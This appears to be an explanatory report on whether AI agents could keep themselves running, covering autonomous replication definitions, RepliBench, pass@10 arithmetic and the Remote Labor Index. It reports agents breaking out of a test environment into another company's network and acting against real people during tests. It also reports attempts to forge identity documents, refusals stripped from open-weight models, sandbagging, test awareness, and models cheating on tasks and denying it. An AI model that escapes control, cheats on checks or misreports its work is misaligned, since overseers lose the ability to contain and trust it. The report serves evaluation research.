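# Judging whether AI agents can sustain themselves: progress on each capability they need

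## What an agent needs to keep itself running

A self-sustaining AI agent is a program built around a language model that obtains enough money and computing power to keep running without a human sponsor. Agents today normally depend on a person or firm that pays for the model, owns the accounts they log in with, and restarts them when they crash. Since 2023 researchers have been testing how much of that support an agent could supply for itself. The answer depends both on how capable the model is and on whether anyone will pay for the agent's work, rent it a computer and let it open an account.

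### The model and the scaffold

A language model by itself takes in text, outputs text and stops. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. That software, called the scaffold, consists of the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in roughly this sense. Other writers call it a "harness", including Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*.

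For an early test described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built agents that run a bare form of the loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then one action, such as a command to run. The scaffold executes the action on a separate virtual computer and adds the result to the text the model receives at the next step. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer or the run gets stuck.

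A model sees only what its scaffold passes to it, so the same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another, and a failure shows only what it cannot do in the scaffold tested. Gertler and colleagues cite results from SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another. That is roughly one task solved against six, and the comparison did not control for how much computing each setup used, so the sixfold difference is weak evidence. They also report that GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a general-purpose scaffold and 21.5% with one written for those tasks.

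### Buying access or renting the machine

The model has to run on somebody's hardware, and there are two ways for an agent to arrange that.

The simpler option is to pay a company for access to its model. The scaffold runs on a small computer and sends text to the company's servers, which return the model's reply. The company bills by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. The LessWrong essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives a hypothetical example in which an agent starts with 50 dollars, wins a 40-dollar job on the freelance site Upwork, and spends 30 dollars on tokens to do it, making a profit of 10 dollars.

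In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted an email from an agent "about 12 days old" that asked for paid freelance work to fund its tokens. Bronsdon (2026) read the thread and hired the agent, as described in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*.

The other way is to run an open-weight model on rented computers. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that make up the network. The agent then consists of a large file of weights, a program that runs it, and the scaffold, all of which can be moved. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore counts an agent as copied when the weights and the agent script run on another machine and the copy can do the same task.

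An agent that buys tokens from a company loses access if the company closes its account, and many of the strongest models have no downloadable version to fall back on. An agent with its own copy of the weights can move to another host, but it needs powerful processors, which usually cost money by the hour even when the agent has no work. An agent that buys tokens spends almost nothing while it waits.

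A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without a human approving each payment, but operators can still shut down its model or the servers it runs on. For this reason, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rejects the claim, made by some projects, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

### The 2023 definition

The usual starting point for tests in this area is "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, a term from ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which has since become the organisation METR. On the definition that Kinniment and colleagues gave, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

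- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The definition does not require the agent to steal its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left that out so that the threshold would still be informative if someone else had already leaked or stolen the weights.

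Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks. The agents completed only four: finding a password in a filesystem, placing a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read stories and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, but that the tests could not rule it out in the next generation of models.

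### Staying alive and making copies

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) includes both keeping itself running and copying itself, but an agent can do one without the other. It can keep itself running for years as a single instance on one server, or copy itself to another computer without earning any money if someone else supplies the computers.

An agent's ability to keep itself running can be studied separately from its ability to copy itself. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running for about twelve weeks without requiring them to replicate, under a budget that made running out of money fatal. Humans set up the accounts and repaired failures. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) is about copying, and its title doesn't claim that the systems earn a living. The same paper quotes Anthropic's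 variant of the ARA test, which lists accumulating resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving humans and surviving without human intervention, but not copying.

An agent can also slip out of human control without copying its weights or obtaining its own computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls them rogue but not sovereign. They never copied their weights or tried to obtain their own computers, and they kept running on OpenAI's hardware, where OpenAI could have switched them off.

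Judging whether an agent can support itself starts with whether it can keep itself running. Every copy adds its own computing costs, so an agent that loses money loses it faster with each copy. Ball regards this running cost as the only limit on the spread of agents that is intrinsic to the technology. Ordinary software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy and run.

### The "self-sovereign agent"

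*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, gives the most developed recent account of an agent that supports itself financially. It lists four properties such an agent needs. Operational independence means working without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means acquiring and spending enough resources to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means being able to move or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means changing its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

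That is a stricter standard than self-sustaining, because of persistence. An agent that pays its bills on one server, and would vanish if the hosting company pulled the plug, is self-sustaining without being self-sovereign. Qu and colleagues allow for this by arranging the properties in four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Browse, run code and call services over long tasks | The sponsor stops the process or withdraws the credentials |
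| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend money, with revenue covering costs | The host closes the machine or account it runs on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new instances elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | Takedowns that outpace new instances, or a change in rules or markets that its methods don't suit |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and deploy them | No single party, if everything works |

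An agent becomes self-sustaining in the plain sense at Level 2. But the ordering is a little too neat because it reserves adaptation for the top level, while an agent at Level 2 already has to cope with a client who changes the brief or a website that changes its login page. The 2023 definition seems more accurate because it treats changing strategy as necessary for any agent to survive.

#### The break-even condition

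The threshold for Level 2 is an inequality. Over some chosen period, a day or a week, expected revenue must at least equal the cost of operating:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\geq\; C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{tx}}$$

On the left, $R$ is everything the agent takes in over the period, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its average over good and bad luck. The costs on the right are:

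- $C_{\text{inf}}$, inference: running the model, whether the agent pays by the token or for processor time;
- $C_{\text{cloud}}$, rented servers and storage;
- $C_{\text{tool}}$, outside tools and paid services that the agent calls on;
- $C_{\text{retry}}$, the waste from failed attempts and repeats;
- $C_{\text{tx}}$, fees on cryptocurrency transactions.

Failed attempts also use tokens and server time, so if the retry term covers them, the other terms must describe a run without failures to avoid counting the same money twice. Processor rental could also count as either inference or cloud spending, and should be included in only one. The formula has no term for a freelance marketplace's commission, which has to be subtracted from $R$, or for the hours of a human who fixes the agent when it breaks. Omitting those hours can make a sponsored agent appear to break even.

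Meeting the condition does not guarantee survival either. Suppose the Upwork agent, which starts with 50 dollars, takes jobs that each cost 30 dollars to do and pay 40 only if the client is satisfied. The agent breaks even when three clients in four pay. If four in five pay, expected revenue is 32 dollars a job, so the condition holds. But there is a one-in-five chance that the first client refuses to pay, which leaves the agent with 20 dollars, too little to finish a second job. Qu and colleagues mention reserves to absorb this kind of variance, but the inequality does not include them.

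#### How near is near-term?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* mainly argues that such systems are "a near-term possibility". Cryptographic wallets already let whoever holds the key control money without a bank or a named owner. Software can already rent cloud servers. Agents have earned money, and they can write and test changes to their own code. The paper argues that combining these capabilities makes a Level 4 agent an engineering prospect.

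The weak step is the putting together, and Qu and colleagues are candid about most of what stands in the way. They concede four barriers:

- **Realistic paid work.** Agents do well on narrow tasks such as writing code and much worse on whole commissions. The paper cites a 2025 result of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects.
- **Measuring profit.** There is no comprehensive benchmark that counts revenue and cost together, so an agent can finish the job and lose money on it unnoticed.
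- **Reliability over long runs.** An agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through everything after it.
- **Self-modification.** A change that improves one behaviour can break another that used to work.

The paper cites an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about 200 dollars in a week, but it gives no figure for what the agent cost to run, so we can't tell whether it made a profit. Elsewhere the paper mentions MiniMax M2.5, a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to operate, or about 168 dollars a week if it runs continuously. The agent's revenue might just cover that if a model this cheap could do the same work and there were no other costs.

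A wider objection is that economic self-sufficiency is too hard. Qu and colleagues grant that this is "valid near-term" and helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, which is in tension with their headline claim. They reply that an agent need not be good at everything or profitable all the time, because a narrow line of business or intermittent earning would be enough. That is a fair point for an agent that buys tokens and can sit idle cheaply, but it helps much less if the agent rents processors by the hour. A narrow line of business may also stop being profitable once other agents find it. Hyperdimensional predicts that competition will push gig work down to subsistence prices.

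The list of barriers omits identity. The paper acknowledges that an agent has no legal identity and so struggles to use ordinary banks. It notes that some model providers and cloud services accept cryptocurrency. That may let an agent pay its bills, but it does little to help one sell through a marketplace that checks its users' identities.

### The capabilities to judge

Taken together, the 2023 definition and the self-sovereign account leave five capabilities on which to judge an agent:

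- **Earning:** finding paid work and doing it well enough, and cheaply enough, to come out ahead.
- **Computing:** renting machines, configuring them and keeping a model running on them or connected to them.
- **Identity:** opening and keeping the accounts that work and payment require, including where a bank or platform runs a know-your-customer check, which establishes that a customer is a real, identified person or firm.
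- **Recovery:** noticing its own errors and repairing them over days or weeks.
- **Adaptation:** coping with obstacles that nobody planned for, such as a new platform rule or a line of work that dries up.

To keep running, an agent needs to earn money, collect it, spend it on a computer and restart itself after a crash. Failing at any one of these can stop it.

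## How to read a test of one capability

Most of the evidence on these five capabilities comes from component tasks, in which the testers set everything up to a certain point, ask the agent to do one step and check the result. In an end-to-end task, the agent has to do every step itself and connect each one to the next. Component tasks are cheaper and safer to run, and a failure shows which step went wrong. But the score depends heavily on the setup, so the same model can look competent or hopeless at the same step under different setups.

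RepliBench is a good suite to practise on, because AISI has published two sets of results from it and scored them in different ways.

### What RepliBench tests

AISI released the suite in April 2025. It started from the outcome it was worried about, an agent that copies itself across the internet, and worked backwards with a modified form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. That gave four domains: obtaining model weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there. AISI split each domain into smaller abilities until it had ones it could test. The paper, *RepliBench* (2025), has 20 families of tasks, 86 tasks in all, and results for five models. (AISI's blog post gives 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another, and counts seven models.)

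The table shows what AISI found in spring 2025 and the best score any model had reached in each domain by the third quarter of that year.

| Domain | Example task | What the testers supplied or simplified | Finding, spring 2025 | Top score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server | Defences of a chosen strength | Success against simple defences, difficulty with realistic ones | 80% |
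| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check | Simulated services, including email and text-message verification; a simple version of the check | Strong on cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments; some success at talking simulated people out of money; complete failure on the identity check | 84% (for obtaining compute) |
| Replicating onto compute | Put working copies on a network of machines, each able to do the same again | The machines | Models could write self-propagating programs but struggled to deploy agents robustly | 46% |
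| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | The machines and a fixed specification | Models struggled to set up a lasting deployment from scratch | 70% |

Some of what RepliBench tests has little to do with whether an agent can support itself. "Obtaining weights" means getting them out of a controlled environment, which an agent that buys tokens or runs an open-weight model never has to do. AISI's examples of making money include persuading simulated people to hand it over, but not doing a job for a client. RepliBench is therefore useful evidence on computing and identity, but provides almost no evidence on earning a living.

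AISI deliberately claims only that a model that can't do all the tasks in the suite probably can't replicate on its own. A perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even the claim about failure has a gap, because an agent that fails a task may have another route. For example, an agent that can't pass a bank's identity check can still look for a host that takes cryptocurrency.

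The later figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two closed models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Each figure in the table's last column is the top score in its domain, so the four figures could come from four different models. AISI names the headings but not the 11 evaluations, and it has changed the heading "obtaining resources" to "obtain compute". A reader therefore can't tell whether the evaluations still include the identity check that every model failed in the spring. AISI also writes that models struggle to maintain access to new computers, yet the top score there is 70%, only ten points below the one for obtaining weights. Presumably the other leading models did much worse than the best one.

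AISI had published no newer RepliBench scores by late November 2026, so these scores describe models more than a year old. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) is the nearest thing to an update. It found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. The 46% for replicating onto compute is almost certainly out of date, though Anthropic's tests are too different from AISI's to show by how much.

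### One attempt or ten

The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. Pass@10 usually means the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, a convention that comes from tests of code-writing models. If the paper uses that definition, a model can score above 50% even if it fails most of its attempts.

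Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All ten fail with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, so

$$\text{pass@10} = 1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

Setting this to 0.5 gives $p = 1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.067$. A model that succeeds on about one attempt in fifteen scores 50%.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
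|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | practically nil |
| 20% | 89% | practically nil |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

For a whole family of tasks, 6.7% is the lowest average success rate per attempt that fits a pass@10 of 50%. If a family had two tasks, one that the model always solved and one that it never solved, its pass@10 and its average success rate per attempt would both be 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's real rate on those 15 families could be anywhere from about 7% to 100%. AISI's blog post describes the latest models as able to "reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks". They may well have been, but clearing a threshold that a 7% success rate can clear is not evidence of reliability.

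Best-of-ten is a sensible measure for AISI's purpose, because ten failures in a row are better evidence than one that a model can't do something dangerous. It is much less suited to judging whether an agent can sustain itself, because such an agent has to pay for its failures. At a 6.7% success rate, it needs about 15 attempts per success on average, so if an attempt costs $2, each success costs about $30. The agent also has to notice which attempt worked. In a benchmark, the testers' grading does this for it. And some steps don't allow ten tries, since a client who gets bad work may not come back, and a provider may block an applicant after a failed identity check.

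The *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead uses the average success rate. AISI ran each task ten times per model and took the share of attempts that succeeded, so three successes in ten count as 0.3, whereas best-of-ten would count them as a success. The "over 60%" of summer 2025 is therefore a much stronger result than the "over 50%" of the spring, and the two figures don't belong on the same trend line. An average also doesn't show how successes are spread across the evaluations. An agent with perfect scores on seven of the 11 evaluations and zero on the other four would average 64%, and so would an agent with middling scores on all 11. The second agent may be able to get through all 11 by retrying, while the first would still fail four.

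Some abilities need a stricter measure than either, because the agent has to succeed every time. For example, it has to pay its hosting bill each month, so the last column of the table is the relevant one. An agent that pays correctly nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of getting through ten months without a mistake. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, found that the performance of open-weight models collapsed when they had to repeat the work, so one-attempt scores overstated what they could do reliably. The benchmark had not yet covered the strongest closed models, so it's unknown whether their performance collapses too.

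### Hints and partial credit

Testers can make a task easier without changing its name. The drop from 15 families to 9 on RepliBench's hardest variants is one sign of how much this matters. In one of AISI's biology tests, for example, models have to retrieve pieces of DNA sequence from an online database. In the easy variant the testers supply the database keys, and in the hard one the model has to work out which pieces it needs. Both are fair tests, but only the hard one resembles what an agent would face on its own.

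Partial credit can also mislead. A test can award points for each requirement the agent meets (a partial score) or count only the tasks on which it meets all of them (a pass rate). *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports both for the same work. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then tests each finished product in a browser, as a customer would, by working through a set of test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model delivered a fully working product.

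Which number to use depends on what the paying client will accept. A client who commissioned a booking site might accept one with a broken filter, or might refuse to pay until the filter works. Steps such as configuring a server usually have to be completed in full, since a server that is 98% configured may not start.

Dividing a long task into milestones raises a similar problem. In AISI's simulated computer network, an attacker must find a series of nine "flags", short pieces of text that mark progress. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the first three, each scored in isolation. Models were increasingly able to find the easiest but rarely found the other two. These scores help locate the hard part, but they don't show how often a single run completes the whole task.

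### Simulated services and human help

RepliBench runs in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where AISI could arrange them. This setup is the main reason to discount its good scores. A simulated sign-up page doesn't change its layout, and it may not have a fraud team checking new accounts. AISI says controlled tests can miss problems such as delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting systems together, and that a real agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone detecting it.

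*SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, argues that earlier experiments often left out persistence and under-represented ordinary constraints such as having to find the money for computing. RepliBench does test persistence, but the testers provide the machines in its replication tasks, so the results don't show whether the agent could have afforded them.

Anthropic's result for GLM-5.2 also came from a simplified test. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that the testers had removed some security steps. The result is good evidence that the model can join the steps together, but much weaker evidence that it could do so against secured machines.

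Realistic tests have become harder to run. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations, since a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs during 2026, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a rethink of how it designs them. These precautions are sensible, but published scores for the riskier abilities will probably still come from simulations as a result.

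Human help is easy to overlook because testers often give it before the test starts. They may hand the agent an account that is already logged in, a funded wallet or a working payment card. Masumori and colleagues' agents, for instance, used accounts that people had opened. In a component task, help with neighbouring steps is normal and does not distort the result, but help with the step under test does. Readers should check the description of the method for such help, since testers seldom report it beside the score. In its 2025 conclusions, AISI warned that replication could emerge through better models or through human help with the parts that models still failed.

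### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, budget and number of attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is.

To measure the effect on its cyber tasks, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model. It changed the instructions, the command-line tool and the structure of the agent, and the model's score rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold also needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used to reach a 25% success rate. For an agent that has to break even, that cuts the cost of running the model, often its largest expense, by almost nine tenths.

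AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that tests with a fixed token budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. A possible reason, from Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), is that some models now keep improving as they use more tokens on a task, even past the most they ever used on one task in training. If so, testers can't assume that scores will level off at a budget they can afford. AISI acknowledges that its own figures may be too low, because it often can't fine-tune the models, doesn't use the maximum budget on each run and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

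A model that fails a test on a small budget may still be able to do the task, while success on an enormous budget is only weak evidence that an agent could make a living at it. The most useful figure for judging whether an agent can support itself would be the smallest budget at which it succeeds reliably, but testers rarely publish it.

### Refusals, cheating and models that notice the test

Some models failed RepliBench tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task when they had taken no action, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to go on after noticing that the environment was a simulation. Others handed in incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to. A total score doesn't separate these failures from those caused by a lack of ability.

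The models' complete failure on the identity check probably reflected a real lack of ability. They did try to produce the required fabricated identity card and matching selfie, but their cards were often crude drawings. AISI expected much better results once newer image generators arrived.

How much weight a refusal deserves depends on the question. If the question is what a model can do, a refusal shouldn't count either way. If it is whether an agent could support itself today, a refusal can be a real obstacle, as long as the agent depends on a company's hosted model and the company keeps its safeguards working. A refusal is much less of an obstacle for an agent running an open-weight model because, as AISI notes, basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained-in refusals.

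A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called "sandbagging". Models can do this when told to. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about holding back, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. This is mildly reassuring for models up to late 2025, but the monitor could only catch what models wrote down, and agents have since become good at working out where they are. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform with some countermeasures in place. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

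Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI looked for cheating by five leading models on cyber tasks in July 2026 and found it in all five. Most of them did not admit it when asked. A shortcut that exploits a flaw in the test won't help an agent outside it. The best protection is to ignore the agent's account and score the actual outcome, such as whether the server is running or the payment arrived.

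### Three grades

Each capability in the sections that follow gets one of three grades.

- **Largely solved:** the agent has a high success rate on a single attempt, in a realistic setting, without human help.
- **Partly solved:** the agent succeeds, but its success depends on repeated attempts, hints or a simplified setting.
- **Bottleneck:** the agent usually fails, or succeeds only with human help.

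What counts as a high success rate depends on how much harm a failure does. An 85% success rate might do for launching a server, where a failure only wastes a few minutes, but it would be poor for anything that could get the agent's only account closed.

An attempt is one run from start to finish, so only a fresh start counts as a new attempt. If an agent's first command fails and it reads the error and tries another, it is still on the same attempt, and responding this way is a good sign. A capability with a success rate of 7% per attempt can still be rated "partly solved", but only if the agent has the resources for the extra attempts and can tell for itself when one has worked. Otherwise the capability is a bottleneck.

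The rule on human help is strict, but it applies only to the ability being tested. If a person has to open the agent's bank account, identity is a bottleneck, however well the agent manages the account afterwards. That help doesn't lower the agent's grade for renting computers. Where the evidence lets us tell refusals from inability, we don't count refusals in the grade and report them separately.

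Under these definitions, RepliBench alone can never show that a capability is largely solved, because its services are simulations. The 84% for obtaining compute is an average over single attempts and supports "partly solved" at most. The identity check was a clear bottleneck in spring 2025, since models failed even a simple version of it. A failure on an easy test is stronger evidence than a success on one, provided the model was trying and had a decent budget.

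Every grade also needs a date, because results can change quickly. Across three releases of one model family, Catasta saw the share of fully working builds on the benchmark's public products rise from 3% to 53%, while the cost of each build fell by more than half. In AISI's simulated attacks, most models stalled in the early stages in late 2025. By the end of April 2026, AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step simulations.

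## Doing paid work: the freelance and remote-work benchmarks

Freelance and remote-work benchmarks test whether an agent can do work that a client would accept, which is one part of earning money. The testers give the agent a job it did not have to win, then judge the work it returns.

The most useful of these benchmarks for this report is the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. Its projects are jobs that human freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients. The top score was 2.5% at launch and 41.3% thirteen months later.

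### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, at an average of $41 per sample. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. The team rejected more than half, added a few dozen from other sources and ended up with 240, in 23 of Upwork's 64 fields. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and games are among the largest groups.

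Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the finished work that the professional delivered. One brief is for two Halloween-themed Facebook adverts that use the client's recipe photos and a coupon code. Another is for a browser game in which falling objects merge into bigger ones. The professionals reported more than 6,000 hours of work in total, at a combined price of about $144,000. The median price is $200 and the median time is 11.5 hours, but a few big projects, the largest at $22,500, pull the averages up to $633 and 28.9 hours.

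The testers give the agent the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the judging software can display. In the first round of tests, they also instructed it not to ask questions. The agent works alone and hands in a folder of files.

Three people then compare the agent's folder with the professional's, which serves as the reference. Each of them chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work falls short of the reference, and a reasonable client would refuse it.
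2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It would be accepted, and it is better than the reference.

The majority decides each project's score, and the automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. The team had also tried scoring projects against a detailed checklist, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

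The judges' standard differs from a real client's. Some clients would accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price, which the judges have to fail. But the judges spend an average of 11 minutes on a project and at most 20, while a client who builds from a floor plan has months to find the mistakes in it. The short judging time didn't matter much in 2025, when most of the agents' mistakes were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer as the work improved.

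They also report that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judgments were right, because about 98 of every 100 deliverables fail and judges could agree that often by rejecting almost everything. The team checked the rare passes by hand, and two of its members re-judged 50 random projects and found no case where the judges had wrongly failed the agent. These checks are more reassuring than the agreement figure, but they date from a time when passes were few enough to check one by one.

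The automation rate counts every project equally, so it can also be a misleading measure of earning power. Manus, the commercial agent that scored 2.5% when the benchmark launched, succeeded on six projects with a combined price of $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of all projects.

Finally, the team left out a lot of freelance work, including jobs that need conversation with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that need a team or physical labour. It also left out search-engine optimisation, because nobody can judge the result immediately. These omissions probably make agents look more capable than they are. But the team also excluded content writing and related fields, because AI models could already do many of those jobs and it would have learned little from testing them. So the index understates how much of the whole freelance market an agent could handle.

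### From 2.5% to 41.3%

None of the six agents in the first round scored much above zero. Manus came first, followed by Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.1% each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was last with 0.8%. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. They found that 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality and 35.7% had missing parts. Another problem, in 17.6%, was corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that contradicted each other, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. In one kind of failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects and audio mixing, logos and adverts, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

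| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
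| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's published score is now 15.8%, but some accounts of the update give 16.1%, which was based on 35 successes in 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the American government restricted access to the model before the testers had results for the other 22 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its score would have been 14.6%. A Chinese report on the update, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, so the gap was unlikely to have distorted the result much. The 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, presumably because the testers were able to finish the set.

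Fable 5 was still first on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in late July. The newest RLI scores are in a comparison table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model announced on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at "high effort", but the same table gives coding scores at a higher setting, so the model may be able to do better. The table also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later that month.

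Small differences in the table mean little. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample of jobs like these, the margin of error around a rate $p$ is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{240}},$$

which for Fable 5.2 is about six percentage points either way, so its rate on similar jobs is probably somewhere between 35% and 47%. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by a single project, which is no difference at all. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by five projects, which could easily be luck. The jump from 43 projects to 99 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is far too large for that.

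### Better models and a better set-up

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the testers changed the models and the models' working conditions, and both changes raised the scores.

The first set-up held the agents back. Sessions lasted an hour by default, and the agents used an average of only $2.34 of the $30 budget for each project. Models that could operate a desktop worked on a Linux machine through a scaffold built by Scale AI, and the others worked through a command line with tools for generating images, speech and video. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, thought that neither suited the work. The desktop had little relevant software installed, and Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux. The command-line agents tended to make videos with the supplied generator, which rendered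 text badly. GPT-5 did worse with the desktop, scoring 0.8% compared with 1.7% with the command line.

By July 2026 the conditions were much more generous. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, and added a tool that lets the model take screenshots, click and type. The machine had more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work, FreeCAD for technical drawing and Audacity for sound. The agents had up to 24 hours for each project and a powerful graphics processor where necessary. The spending cap was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token and would otherwise have hit the limit too often.

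The testers also added a second agent as a critic, because an agent working alone tends to overrate its own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The first agent then revises, and the two repeat this until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results and helped agents turn extra budget into better work, but it published no scores without the critic to show by how much.

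A self-sustaining agent could use the same arrangement, because the critic is software that needs no human. But it would have to pay for the critic's tokens as well as its own, so a good score would cost more than it first appears.

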